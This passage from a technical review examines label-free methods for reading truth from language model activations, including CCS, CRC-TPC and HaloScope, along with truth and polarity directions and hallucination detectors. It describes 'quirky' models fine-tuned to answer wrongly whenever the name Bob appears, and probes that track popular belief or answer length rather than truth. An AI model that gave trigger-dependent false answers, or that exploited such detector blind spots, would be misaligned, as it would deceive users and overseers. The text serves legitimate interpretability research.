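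The methods may have found a representation of what Alice believes. Farquhar and colleagues point out in a footnote that the direction may instead only register whether the word for Alice's opinion and the word at the end are the same, which fits the result equally well and would make the experiment a second version of Banana and Shed. The direction could also represent how expected the final word is, because everybody in the prompt copies Alice, so the expected continuation of "I think it is" is her answer. All three readings support the practical warning that a stated opinion can displace the right answer, but only the first supports the deeper worry about simulated beliefs.

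### Alice's implied opinion

The third experiment tried to separate these readings by never stating Alice's view of the question at hand. Each text was an encyclopaedia entry with two possible topics, and half of the entries were about companies. Each prompt began with three worked examples, which in the modified version described Alice as an anti-capitalist who always gives the wrong answer when the topic is a company. To predict Alice's answer to a new question about a company, a model has to identify the topic and then reverse the answer.

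The results were weaker. On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS seeds gave Alice's wrong answers for companies while doing well on the other topics. The researchers had fixed each probe's sign using only the other topics, so a badly chosen sign doesn't explain this. But CRC-TPC and k-means mostly gave the right answers for companies too. T5-FLAN-XXL was accurate with either prompt. On T5-11B, CCS was only about 60% accurate on the other topics with either prompt and did much better on companies, which suggests it had mostly learned to tell whether an entry was about a company.

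The right answer in this experiment is also debatable, because the contrast texts end with a sentence reporting that Alice says "Choice 1", rather than with "The topic is choice 1". If Alice always answers wrongly about companies, a probe that predicts the wrong choice is arguably classifying that sentence correctly. I therefore treat this experiment as evidence that CCS can find different features with different random seeds, but as only suggestive evidence that it finds a character's beliefs.

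The researchers also looked for clearer cases, using statements that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs. They found mostly inconsistent probes with low accuracy. They still thought the hypothesis was probably right, but they were less confident than before.

### Prompt wording and shared errors

Farquhar and colleagues added distractors deliberately in the earlier experiments, but in the fourth they compared three ordinary prompts for TruthfulQA. The default prompt gave a question and an answer and asked whether the answer was true. The "literal" prompt added an opening instruction to take questions literally and avoid common myths. The "professor" prompt presented this instruction as one given to a Professor Smith.

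On Chinchilla, accuracy was poor with the default prompt and better with the literal and professor prompts, especially for CRC-TPC and k-means. Since the literal prompt also helped, the gain didn't depend on the professor. T5-11B mostly stayed near chance with all three prompts, and the differences between prompts were less systematic on T5-FLAN-XXL.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method that detected knowledge wouldn't be sensitive to such details of the prompt. This seems too strong, because CCS depends on the model judging whether the answer is true while it reads the text, and a warning about myths could well make it do so. But someone without labels still can't tell which prompt gives better accuracy, and has no principled reason to prefer one.

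The last experiment measured how often CCS and CRC-TPC gave the same answer. If two methods are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they should agree on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of questions. The actual agreement was higher than calculated this way for every combination of model and dataset. The researchers take this as a sign that the consistency loss contributes little and that future methods built on different principles may fail in similar ways. Some of the agreement probably arises because some questions are harder than others, and any two methods will tend to fail on the hard ones. The fact that CRC-TPC follows the same distractors as CCS is stronger evidence.

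### Many different probes with similar accuracy

Roger found that CCS can fit many different directions even when no distractor has been added. Over 20 rounds, Roger fitted a series of CCS probes, each with a direction at right angles to all the earlier ones. The experiments covered UnifiedQA and GPT-J, on datasets where a probe trained with labels reached at least 90% accuracy. Average accuracy fell only slightly across the rounds. For a UnifiedQA probe trained on all the datasets together, removing the first direction lowered accuracy from 92% to 91%.

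The high scores of Roger's untrained probes are consistent with this explanation. If the differences within pairs form two groups that lie far apart, almost any direction separates them to some extent. Ordinary CCS runs with different seeds found fairly similar directions on these datasets, so the loss and the optimiser favour some directions over others. But a direction that CCS finds reproducibly may not be the one the model uses to represent truth.

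Burns replied that 20 directions need not mean 20 features. Many planes can divide two well-separated clusters, and if they all put the same questions on the same side, the differences between them hardly matter. This objection is reasonable, and accuracy alone can't answer it. Answering it would require testing whether the 20 probes disagree on new questions, particularly ones where popular opinion is wrong.

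Roger also found that removing a single direction, the one from the average false activation to the average true one, reduced the accuracy of both CCS and labelled probes to chance. Burns saw this as a sign that there is really only one truth-like feature, but the same thing happens in artificial data that contain several independent clues to the right answer. Removing that direction makes the two averages coincide, which usually leaves little for a linear probe to use, however many features there were at the start.

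### Negated statements

The original explanation of CCS used statements and their negations, but most of the original experiments used question templates. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) instead paired plain statements about science and companies with their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They ran CCS on activations from LLaMA 30b, which has 60 layers.

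The probes reached a low loss but were only 50% to 57% accurate, depending on the run. The table shows results for three late layers. The last two columns give the probe's average output for statements without and with a negation. About half the statements of each kind were true, so a good truth probe should average roughly 0.5 on both.

| Layer | CCS loss | Accuracy (%) | Average output, no negation | Average output, negation |
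|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.009 | 55.2 | 0.968 | 0.035 |
| 56 | 0.003 | 56.8 | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| 52 | 0.013 | 50.2 | 0.389 | 0.601 |

At layers 60 and 56, the probes had learned to detect negation, a trivial solution that normalisation should prevent, even though Levinstein and Herrmann had normalised as in the original method. At layer 52, the probe found some other split that gave a low loss but had nothing to do with truth. A user without labels would have seen only the low losses, and the probe that detected negation most cleanly had the lowest of the three.

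The result is less damaging to standard CCS than it looks, because the probes in the table were small neural networks with a hidden layer of 100 units. Mean subtraction makes it hard for a linear probe to separate the two halves of the data, but a nonlinear probe can use other differences, such as how scattered each half is. However, Levinstein and Herrmann say that their other attempts gave similar outcomes.

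CCS may have failed partly because these layers contained no easily readable signal for the truth of negated statements. In the same paper, labelled probes trained on ordinary statements scored between 37% and 41% on negated science facts, which is worse than guessing. Adding the ordinary versions of those facts and a set of negated company statements to the training data raised the scores to only 53% to 60%. A labelled probe trained on the negated science facts themselves would have been a better check for such a signal.

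### Consistency and belief

Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that a better normalisation wouldn't solve the problem, because consistency cannot isolate truth even in principle. For any statement $x$ and any property $P$, the laws of probability guarantee that

$$\Pr(x \wedge P(x)) + \Pr(\neg x \vee \neg P(x)) = 1.$$

If $P$ means "commonly believed", the first term is the probability that $x$ is both true and commonly believed, and the second is the probability that it isn't both. They conclude that a probe could track "true and commonly believed", or just "believed by most people", and still be consistent.

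The equation is correct, but the first example, "true and commonly believed", doesn't quite fit CCS, which applies the same probe to a statement and its negation. If most people reject a true statement, the statement isn't commonly believed and its negation isn't true, so neither has the property. A probe for that property would give both a probability near 0 and have a high consistency loss. It could avoid this only by treating negated sentences differently, which nonlinear probes evidently can do. "Believed by most people" fits much better. Whenever most people have a view, they accept one statement in the pair and reject the other, so a probe for popular belief has as low a loss as a probe for truth.

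Further rules, such as requiring that "A and B" is never more probable than "A", would exclude some properties. Levinstein and Herrmann expect that even all the laws of probability together would leave many candidates. Any coherent person's beliefs would satisfy every such rule, even if that person were wrong about something important.

A probe trained on labels may also learn the wrong property, such as "true and easy to verify", because people can label only statements whose truth they can determine. Unsupervised methods can also train on disputed or difficult statements, but the extra data helps only if something other than labels distinguishes truth from other properties.

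### Could the candidates be listed and tested?

Burns anticipated much of this in 2022. The CCS authors hadn't claimed to separate what a model believes from what a person would say, and Burns guessed that the models of the time represented only something close to the latter. The hope concerned more capable models, and it had four steps:

1. A model consistently represents only a few truth-like features. It may help to track what is true and what people would say on every question, but there is little use in tracking what Bill Gates would say unless the prompt brings him up.
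2. A method like CCS can find all of these features one after another, by requiring each new one to differ from those before it.
3. One of them is the model's own view.
4. Some further test, again without labels, identifies which one.

Burns expected two to eight candidates to remain before the final step, and thought that even about a thousand would be manageable. The proposed test used questions too hard for any person to answer. On these, a feature representing human opinion should favor neither answer, while one representing the model's own view may strongly favor one. Since people are often confident when they are wrong, the questions can be limited to those on which people have no opinion.

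This test needs probabilities that reflect the model's confidence, and CCS doesn't provide them. As Levinstein and Herrmann observe, a probe that outputs 0.6 and 0.4 can always lower its loss by outputting 0.99 and 0.01, regardless of the model's confidence. The loss therefore pushes a probe for human opinion toward 0 or 1 even on questions where its output should stay near 0.5. Any training set for this purpose would have to leave those questions out.

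Farquhar and colleagues object mainly to the first step. Language models can represent very many features, and among the most useful for predicting internet text are the beliefs of other people, such as different political groups, cultures, superstitious people and celebrities. These beliefs are largely consistent too, so adding more consistency rules to the search doesn't remove them. The simulated characters don't have to be human or ignorant, either. A capable model might simulate someone who knows everything it knows but differs on the single question that matters, and testing on hard questions wouldn't distinguish that character's beliefs from the model's own.

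The disagreement is partly about which features are active at once. A model that can represent a thousand viewpoints may not represent all of them while reading a neutral question, and Burns's first step requires only that it represent few of them then. The Alice experiments show that one sentence in a prompt can make another feature dominant, so the number presumably depends on the prompt. None of the experiments measures how many viewpoints are active under a neutral prompt. Roger argues that the 20 directions already make the search harder than Burns hoped, because combinations of good probes are often good probes too. Including or excluding each of the 20 gives about a million combinations. If they all give the same answers, however, there may be only one feature to test.

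For now, I think Farquhar and colleagues have the stronger argument about current CCS, because it returns one direction and offers no way to check whose view that direction represents. Their claim that every future method will face the problem of simulated beliefs is more speculative, and their experiments support it only weakly.

### The same problem in HaloScope

HaloScope seems more likely than CCS to find a direction that tracks something other than truth, because its membership score uses no property of truth. Its top singular vector can mainly reflect the subject of the question, as in the earlier example, or a feature of the answer such as its length. The following is an inference from how the method works, with invented numbers, not an experimental result.

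Suppose 10% of the answers in a pool are long, 20% are hallucinated, and length and correctness are unrelated. Long and short answers lie 10 units apart along one axis of activation space, and hallucinated and truthful answers lie 5 units apart along a perpendicular axis. The variance is then 9 along the length axis and 4 along the correctness axis, so the top singular vector lies along the length axis. The table gives the membership scores, leaving out a constant factor for $k = 2$.

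| Answers | Share of pool (%) | Score, $k=1$ | Score, $k=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, hallucinated | 2 | 81 | 137.5 |
| Long, truthful | 8 | 81 | 122.5 |
| Short, hallucinated | 18 | 1 | 17.5 |
| Short, truthful | 72 | 1 | 2.5 |

Suppose we mark the top fifth of the pool as hallucinated, breaking ties at random. With $k = 1$, this group includes every long answer, and only 20% of it is hallucinated, the same as in the whole pool. The guessed labels are no better than random, and a classifier trained on them learns to detect length. With $k = 2$, the group still includes every long answer, but the rest are short hallucinated answers, so 60% of the group is hallucinated.

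Validation labels would show that $k = 2$ is better here, and could also help in choosing a layer where correctness stands out, so HaloScope's 100 labels help with identification as well as tuning. They can't help when the distractor predicts errors on the validation set. For example, if 56% of long answers and 16% of short ones were wrong, a detector that responded only to length would have an AUROC of about 61%. It would look moderately useful on that set, but not on a topic where good answers are long.

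A recovered direction could realistically track length instead of truth. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested unsupervised methods on sequences of computer commands, some of them malicious. The methods did poorly even when half of the training sequences were safe, which the researchers attribute to prominent features such as length. They didn't test HaloScope, but their methods included CCS and the top component of the differences within pairs. Using pairs should have cancelled much of the effect of length, a protection HaloScope lacks because it doesn't use pairs.

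HaloScope's high scores in 2024 show only that its direction correlated with correctness on those datasets. A researcher could learn more by adapting the Banana and Shed experiment, adding one word to a random tenth of the answers and another word to the rest, then checking whether the membership score picks out the tenth. The split has to be uneven, because squaring would give two equal groups the same average score.

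## Whether a model has a single truth direction to find

Contrast-consistent search and HaloScope can work only if activations encode truth along roughly the same direction from one input to the next. Probes trained with labels can test this assumption, and results so far suggest that capable models have a shared direction for simple facts in their middle layers. But the direction shifts with the layer, the prompt and the context, and it works poorly for questions that take several steps to answer.

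### Early evidence from labelled probes

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested whether Llama 2 models represent truth in the same way across subjects. They wrote simple statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. To find where a model represents a statement's truth, they took a prompt that ended with a false statement about Chicago and swapped in activations, one at a time, from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which made the statement true. Swaps at the end of the statement and at the full stop after it made the model more likely to answer "TRUE", so Marks and Tegmark read the activations there.

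In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, the top two principal components of these activations separated true from false statements. This was an easy test for a method without labels, because the statements in each dataset differed little except in whether they were true. In the 7-billion-parameter model, comparisons of numbers instead clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty".

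The probes also transferred between subjects. In both larger models, probes trained on comparisons of numbers classified the Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy. This held for logistic regression, CCS and the mean-difference direction, which runs from the average activation for false statements to the average for true ones.

A direction like this might only represent how probable a text is. Negated statements help rule this out, because the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the statement false. Among negated statements about cities, truth and probability had a correlation of −0.63 in the largest model. Probes that Marks and Tegmark trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets of this kind, so the models represent something beyond probability. However, the statements were all uncontroversial, so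 they cannot separate truth from common belief.

### Moving activations along the direction

A probe can read a feature that the model never uses. To check for this, Marks and Tegmark added the probe's direction to the activations of false statements and measured whether the model began to call them true. They scaled the direction so that, according to the probe, it would turn the average false statement into the average true one. If $D$ is the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", the effect is

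$$\frac{D_{\text{false, shifted}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}}.$$

An effect of 0 means nothing changed, and an effect of 1 means the model called false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. A reverse test subtracted the direction from true statements. The table shows the effects on Spanish translations for probes fitted on cities.

| Probe, fitted on statements about cities and their negations | 13B: false to true | 13B: true to false | 70B: false to true | 70B: true to false |
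|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |

All three directions influenced the model's answers, including the one that CCS found without labels. They had very similar accuracy on these translations, but in the 13-billion-parameter model the mean difference was far more effective at making the model treat false statements as true. So accuracy is a poor guide to which direction the model uses.

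The intervention doesn't prove that the direction represents truth either. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the mean difference between activations on likely and unlikely text had effects of 0.70 and 0.54, although it classified truth poorly. Truth and probability had a correlation of 0.95 on these translations, so making a statement seem more plausible may have been enough to produce the effects.

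### Four statements and two axes

Negating a statement that a city is in a particular country reverses its truth but leaves the city and the country the same. Suppose a model's activations have one axis for truth and another for whether the city and the country belong together (association), and that association has twice the effect of truth.

| Statement | Truth | Truth axis | Association axis | Score on the affirmative direction |
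|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | True | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Paris is in Japan | False | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| Paris is not in France | False | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| Paris is not in Japan | True | 1 | −2 | −3 |

A researcher who has only the two affirmative statements would find the direction (1, 2), which runs from the false one to the true one. Multiplying each activation's coordinates by these weights and adding the results gives the last column. The direction classifies both affirmative statements correctly and both negated ones incorrectly. If the effects of truth and association were swapped, the affirmative direction would be (2, 1) and would classify all four statements correctly. If the two effects were equal, both negated statements would score zero.

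*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) reports this kind of structure in real models. It describes a two-dimensional subspace with one direction that separates true from false statements, whether they are affirmative or negated, and another whose sign flips when a statement is negated. Later papers call the second one the polarity direction, and it corresponds to the association axis in the example.

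The reversal can be almost complete. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) fitted a direction on affirmative statements in Qwen2.5-1.5B. This direction reached an AUROC of 98.1% on new affirmative statements and 7.9% on negated ones. A general direction, the average of the affirmative and negated truth directions, reached 95.4% on the negated statements. The cosine similarity between the affirmative and negated directions was −0.415. If those two directions are equally long, the polarity part is about 1.6 times as large as the general part, which is close to the example.

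### Model size and layer

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that failures on negated statements come more from the model than from the probe. They trained four kinds of labelled probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions, counting any AUROC above 50% as success. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in its instruction-tuned version. These counts show that the reversal disappears in larger models, but not that the probes became accurate.

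Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found a similar change within a single model. They trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on affirmative statements about cities. Between layers 4 and 10, the probes had an AUROC near 100% on affirmative statements and near 0% on negated ones. In the middle layers, they worked on both.

Their measurements of variance explain the change. At layer 7, the polarity direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction for about 10%. Because variance grows with the square of the effect, polarity had roughly twice the effect, as in the four-statement example. At layer 12 each direction accounted for about 33%, and in later layers the general direction accounted for more than polarity. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace, which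 Bürger and colleagues had studied at layer 12, is a stage in the model's processing and not a fixed property of truth.

This also makes the effect of model size harder to interpret. Bao and colleagues probed Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12 and its instruction-tuned version at layer 13, close to the point where the two directions are equal. The probes might have succeeded on more topics a few layers later.

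### Measuring polarity errors in CCS probes

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, proposed two measures of whether a CCS probe treats opposite statements coherently. They used pairs of safe and harmful statements and completed each with "Yes" and "No". Let $s^+$ and $s^-$ be the probe's outputs for the safe statement with "Yes" and "No", and $h^+$ and $h^-$ its outputs for the harmful one. Polar consistency is

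$$\text{PC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(s^+ - h^-)^2 + (s^- - h^+)^2\right]\cdot \operatorname{sign}(s^+ - h^+)\cdot \operatorname{sign}(h^- - s^-).$$

Accepting the safe statement should go with rejecting the harmful one, so the squares are small for a coherent probe. The value is negative when the "Yes" texts favour one statement and the "No" texts favour the other. The contradiction index is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both:

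$$\text{CI} = s^+h^+ + s^-h^-.$$

The first three rows below are illustrations from the paper. The last shows a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything.

| Case | $s^+$ | $s^-$ | $h^+$ | $h^-$ | PC | CI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the safe statement | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Favours the harmful statement | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| Contradictory | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.46 | −0.21 | 0.74 |
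| Uninformative | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Polar consistency alone cannot distinguish a coherent probe from an uninformative one, so it has to be used with the contradiction index. Even together, the measures do not show which end of a probe's direction corresponds to true, because reversing a coherent probe barely changes them.

Sadiekh and colleagues tested 16 models. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, 28% of layers separated safe from harmful statements with at least 75% accuracy, compared with 1.6% in smaller models. For the accurate layers in the larger models, the median contradiction index was 0.41, close to the 0.5 of an uninformative probe, so the probes' outputs were still quite contradictory.

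A control test replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed polar consistency by 0.274 and the contradiction index by 0.322 on average. Switching between negated pairs and rephrased pairs changed them by only 0.030 and 0.073. The measures therefore respond to the meaning of "not". But good scores don't show that a probe tracks truth, because the statements concern harm, and a feature such as approval of a group would also reverse under negation.

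### Harder questions and different prompts

Probes transfer to other kinds of question with mixed results. Bao and colleagues trained probes on simple statements, then used one to filter Llama-3.1-8B's answers to TriviaQA questions, with 20 answers per question. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were correct, compared with 55.3% before filtering. These figures imply that only about 20% of the rejected answers were correct, so the probe was useful, but also that it accepted almost two-thirds of the wrong answers.

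The same probes did better on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, than probes trained on MMLU itself, so clean, simple statements may be better training data than the questions a probe will be used on. Wrong worked examples in the prompt made almost no difference, which suggests that the probes responded only to the final answer.

Poulis and colleagues varied how many steps it takes to check a statement. A probe trained on single statements about cities also worked on negated statements and on two statements joined by "and". It failed on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities did little better, with an AUROC of 57% on lists of five. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 82%, so the activations for those lists contained a signal that the probe trained on shorter lists didn't detect.

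The same pattern appeared in arithmetic. A probe trained on sums with one operation transferred well to facts about cities, with an average AUROC of 96%, but much less well to sums with two or three operations. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the model could answer these questions. For the hardest sums, the model may not have computed the answer by the end of the statement.

The truth direction also depends on the prompt. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a statement made the direction for simple facts almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. Differently worded questions gave similar directions, so the direction depended mainly on whether the prompt asked the model to judge the statement. Asking also improved transfer from arithmetic to facts, with the AUROC reaching 100% for sums with one operation.

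Poulis and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues (2024), who found that probes trained on one task transferred poorly, but that training on more than 40 datasets improved transfer. This suggests that a more general direction exists but that a single dataset isn't enough to identify it.

### The effect of earlier sentences

Other sentences in the prompt can also move a statement along the truth direction. Schouten and colleagues put premises before answers to science questions and labelled the premises as correct. For example, the premise that New York is in the northern hemisphere bears on when its days are shortest. They tested logistic regression and contrast-consistent reflection, their label-free variant of CCS, on Llama-2-7b. The last column shows the effect of an unrelated premise on the output, divided by the effect of the relevant premise.

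| Probe | Training data | Output with no premise | With supporting premise | With contradicting premise | Effect of unrelated premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | No premises | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.90 |
| Logistic regression | With premises | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| Reflection | No premises | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.22 |
| Reflection | With premises | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.67 |

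A premise that supports an answer should make it more probable, so the shifts in the middle columns are reasonable. But unrelated premises shifted the output more than half as much as relevant ones, and sometimes just as much. Training with premises reduced this error but didn't remove it. Premises helped the label-free probe most, raising its accuracy from 63% to 87%. *How Context Shapes Truth* is somewhat more encouraging, since relevant context usually changed the truth direction more than random context did.

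Schouten and colleagues also moved the premises' activations along each probe's direction in layers 8 to 14 of Llama-2-13b. Moving a premise's activations towards "false" lowered the probability that the probe assigned to answers that followed from the premise, by up to about 10 percentage points, and raised the probability it assigned to answers that the premise contradicted. The reflection direction had a larger effect than the logistic regression direction. This is further evidence that a direction found without labels can play a causal role, but the experiment didn't measure the effect on the model's own answers.

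### How much of truth fits on one axis

Vicidomini used pairs of affirmative sentences that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". Like CRC-TPC, the method takes the top singular vector of the differences within pairs, but it does not subtract the mean.

The vector doesn't depend on knowing which sentence in each pair is true. If $d_i$ is the difference for pair $i$, the singular vectors depend only on

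$$D^\top D = \sum_i d_i d_i^\top,$$

and replacing $d_i$ with $-d_i$ leaves each term unchanged. Once the pairs exist, the method therefore needs labels only for one choice of sign for the whole dataset.

The table compares this single axis with a labelled probe that can use all the activation's dimensions, both at layer 16 of Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Dataset | Pairs | Single axis (AUROC, %) | Labelled probe (%) | Gap |
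|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common facts the model can reproduce | 45 | 93.8 | 98.9 | 5.1 |
| CounterFact, which includes obscure facts | 250 | 79.2 | 85.4 | 6.2 |
| CounterFact and TruthfulQA mixed | 250 | 63.8 | 84.1 | 20.3 |

Vicidomini concludes that truth takes up more dimensions when the model doesn't know the facts. The table is weak evidence for this, because the gap grows by only 1.1 points and the first dataset has just 45 pairs. The effect of mixing datasets is much clearer. A single axis then has to serve every kind of statement, while the labelled probe can combine several directions.

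The result also depends on which token the activation comes from. Every sentence ended with a full stop, and the activation came from that token. Without the full stop, the last token was the answer word, and the average gap across six models fell from 9.4 to 1.6 points. Truth then appeared to fit on one axis, but that axis partly reflected which word the answer was.

### How training could produce a truth direction

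Nobody trains a language model to label statements as true or false, so it isn't obvious why a truth direction should exist. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest that false statements tend to appear near other false statements. A model that detects one falsehood can then predict the following text better by assigning higher probability to further falsehoods.

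They tested this with a one-layer model trained on sequences of a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute. Both attributes were correct in a fraction $\rho$ of the sequences and random in the rest. With many possible attributes, knowing which kind of sequence it is reading saves the model $H(\rho)$ bits when it predicts the second attribute, where

$$H(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho).$$

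The saving is 1 bit at $\rho = 0.5$ but only 0.08 bits at $\rho = 0.99$. Even at 0.99, the model slowly learned to separate true from false sequences. It memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches, but the truth direction appeared only after about 7,500.

In a simplified version of the model, the direction arises in three steps:

1. The subject "France" adds a vector for its memorised attribute, "Paris".
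2. The stated attribute subtracts its own vector. If the text says "Paris", the two cancel, but if it says "Rome", both remain. The activation is therefore longer for a false statement.
3. Layer normalisation rescales every activation to the same length. This shrinks the other components more when the statement is false, so a linear probe can use them to tell true from false.

Suppose the other components have a squared length of 12, and a false statement leaves an uncancelled mismatch that adds 4. After normalisation, the other components have length 1 for a true statement and $\sqrt{12/16} \approx 0.87$ for a false one. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without normalisation, no linear probe could separate true from false at the attribute in this model.

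Evidence from real text and models is less direct. In a set of news articles, two events from the same article were both marked as certainly false about twice as often as chance predicts, but an article reporting that an event didn't happen isn't making a false statement. In Llama-3-8B, the correct answer for a fact was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Moving the activations towards the average for true sentences partly reversed such effects. This fits the theory, although Ravfogel and colleagues say that real models probably don't use exactly this mechanism.

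In this account, "true" means that a statement matches what the model has memorised, which is closer to association than to truth. The model would need a further step to reverse the result for a negated sentence. This would fit the finding that polarity-dependent directions dominate the early layers and general ones appear in later layers, but nobody has tested the connection.

It also suggests why learned stereotypes could be hard to detect. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) trained models on fictional people whose surnames predicted their attributes, then asked about people absent from the training data. The more strongly surnames predicted attributes, the more the models followed the pattern and the worse hallucination detectors, including linear probes, performed. If a made-up answer matches a learned pattern, a probe may have little mismatch to detect.

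### Hallucination detectors on new data

Detecting errors in generated answers is harder than classifying short statements. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined detectors on RAGTruth, a dataset in which models answer questions, summarise news and describe businesses from structured data. Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of the business descriptions, 52% of the answers and 46% of the summaries.

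A classifier that ignores the response and calls every business description a hallucination had an AUROC of 71.2%. ReDeEP, a leading detector based on the model's internal computations, had 73.3%, and SAPLMA, a small network trained on labelled activations, had 70.4%. Within single tasks, ReDeEP's AUROC fell to 64% on answers, 58% on summaries and 40% on business descriptions. Much of its overall score therefore seems to come from recognising the task, which a linear probe could do perfectly from the last layer's activations.

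They then took detectors trained or tuned on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of questions about passages. AUROC was 51.6% for ReDeEP, 51.4% for logistic regression and 55.2% for SAPLMA. Some of the drop may come from differences in labeling, since people labeled RAGTruth and a language model labeled SQuAD. But logistic regression had reached 64% to 69% within the RAGTruth tasks, so the activations did contain a signal there that failed to carry over to SQuAD.

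Dubanowska and colleagues didn't test CCS or HaloScope, and the two methods can be retrained on unlabelled data from a new task. Retraining doesn't solve the problem of choosing settings, though. On the Dolly dataset, ReDeEP scored 62.2% with settings chosen on Dolly and 50.1% with settings chosen on RAGTruth. HaloScope's layer, threshold and number of singular vectors could be just as specific to a dataset.

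### Consequences for CCS

How a researcher forms contrast pairs determines whether polarity is a problem for CCS. In the four-statement example, "Paris is in France" is at (1, 2) and "Paris is not in France" is at (−1, 2). Subtracting the second from the first gives (2, 0), so the association coordinate cancels and only the truth coordinate remains. Pairing a statement with its negation should therefore lead CCS to the general direction, if the model's activations at that layer already represent whether the negated sentence is true. Activations in an early layer may not, which could contribute to the failures on negated statements described earlier.

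When pairs swap the country instead, truth and association both reverse perfectly within each pair, so consistency cannot distinguish them. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan" differ by (2, 4), and their negated versions differ by (−2, 4). Selecting for variance therefore picks association, which is right for affirmative statements and wrong for negated ones. Vicidomini observed this in practice with a mix of affirmative and negated pairs, where the top singular vector had a cosine similarity of 0.959 with the polarity direction and only 0.157 with the general truth direction. Solving for several directions at once, as the eigenproblem does, could recover both, but someone would still have to identify which one is truth.

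### Consequences for HaloScope

HaloScope does not use contrast pairs, so it cannot use them to cancel association. Suppose all the answers in a pool are affirmative and 80% are truthful. In the example, the pool's average is (0.6, 1.2), and the membership score with one singular vector is 0.8 for truthful answers and 12.8 for hallucinated ones. If half of each group were negated instead, association would have a variance of 4 and truth only 0.64. The top singular vector would then align with association, and every answer would score 4. With a second singular vector and weighting by singular values, hallucinated answers would again score higher than truthful ones, but only by about 24%.

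Short generated answers rarely contain negations, so mixing tasks is probably a bigger risk than negation. In a pool like RAGTruth, the top singular vector could reflect the prompt's format, just as it could reflect the answer's length. HaloScope might then get a respectable AUROC just by distinguishing between tasks. Running it separately on each task would prevent this, but each pool would be smaller.

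## Stress tests and repairs

Label-free methods are hardest to check on questions whose answers nobody knows, which is where they would be most useful. Researchers therefore test them on questions with known answers, add a distractor (another feature that the model represents prominently), and see whether the method finds the distractor or the truth. In these tests, CCS sometimes recovers the right answer from models trained to give wrong ones. Changing its normalisation step helps against some distractors, but no repair has worked reliably against all of them. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of HaloScope.

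### Quirky language models

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and incorrectly when it contains the name Bob. They fine-tuned eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions, producing 96 quirky models. EleutherAI later tested VINC-S on similar models.

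Bob's errors follow rules. In the addition questions, Bob accepts a result only if its first digit is one too high, so the model learns to accept "22 + 59 = 81" for Alice and "22 + 59 = 91" for Bob. In questions about whether one sentence implies another, Bob's answer depends only on whether the second sentence contains a negation word such as "not". These errors make a harder test than random ones because the model can represent Bob's answer as a separate feature, much as it might represent a common misconception.

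On Alice's prompts, the true answer and the answer the model is about to give are the same, so a probe fitted there could learn either. On Bob's prompts they differ, so testing the probe there shows which one it learned. Mallen and colleagues also fitted probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This imitates the situation of a person who can check only easy answers but needs to know whether hard ones are true.

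They scored each probe by the share of a gap that it recovers:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

For the hard questions, the ceiling is 87%, the AUROC of a labelled probe on Alice's prompts. The floor is 53%, the AUROC of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers but scored against the truth. A probe with an AUROC of 70% therefore recovers half the gap.

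| Probe | Alice to Bob, all questions (% of gap) | Alice's easy to Bob's hard | All data to Bob's hard |
|---|---|---|---|
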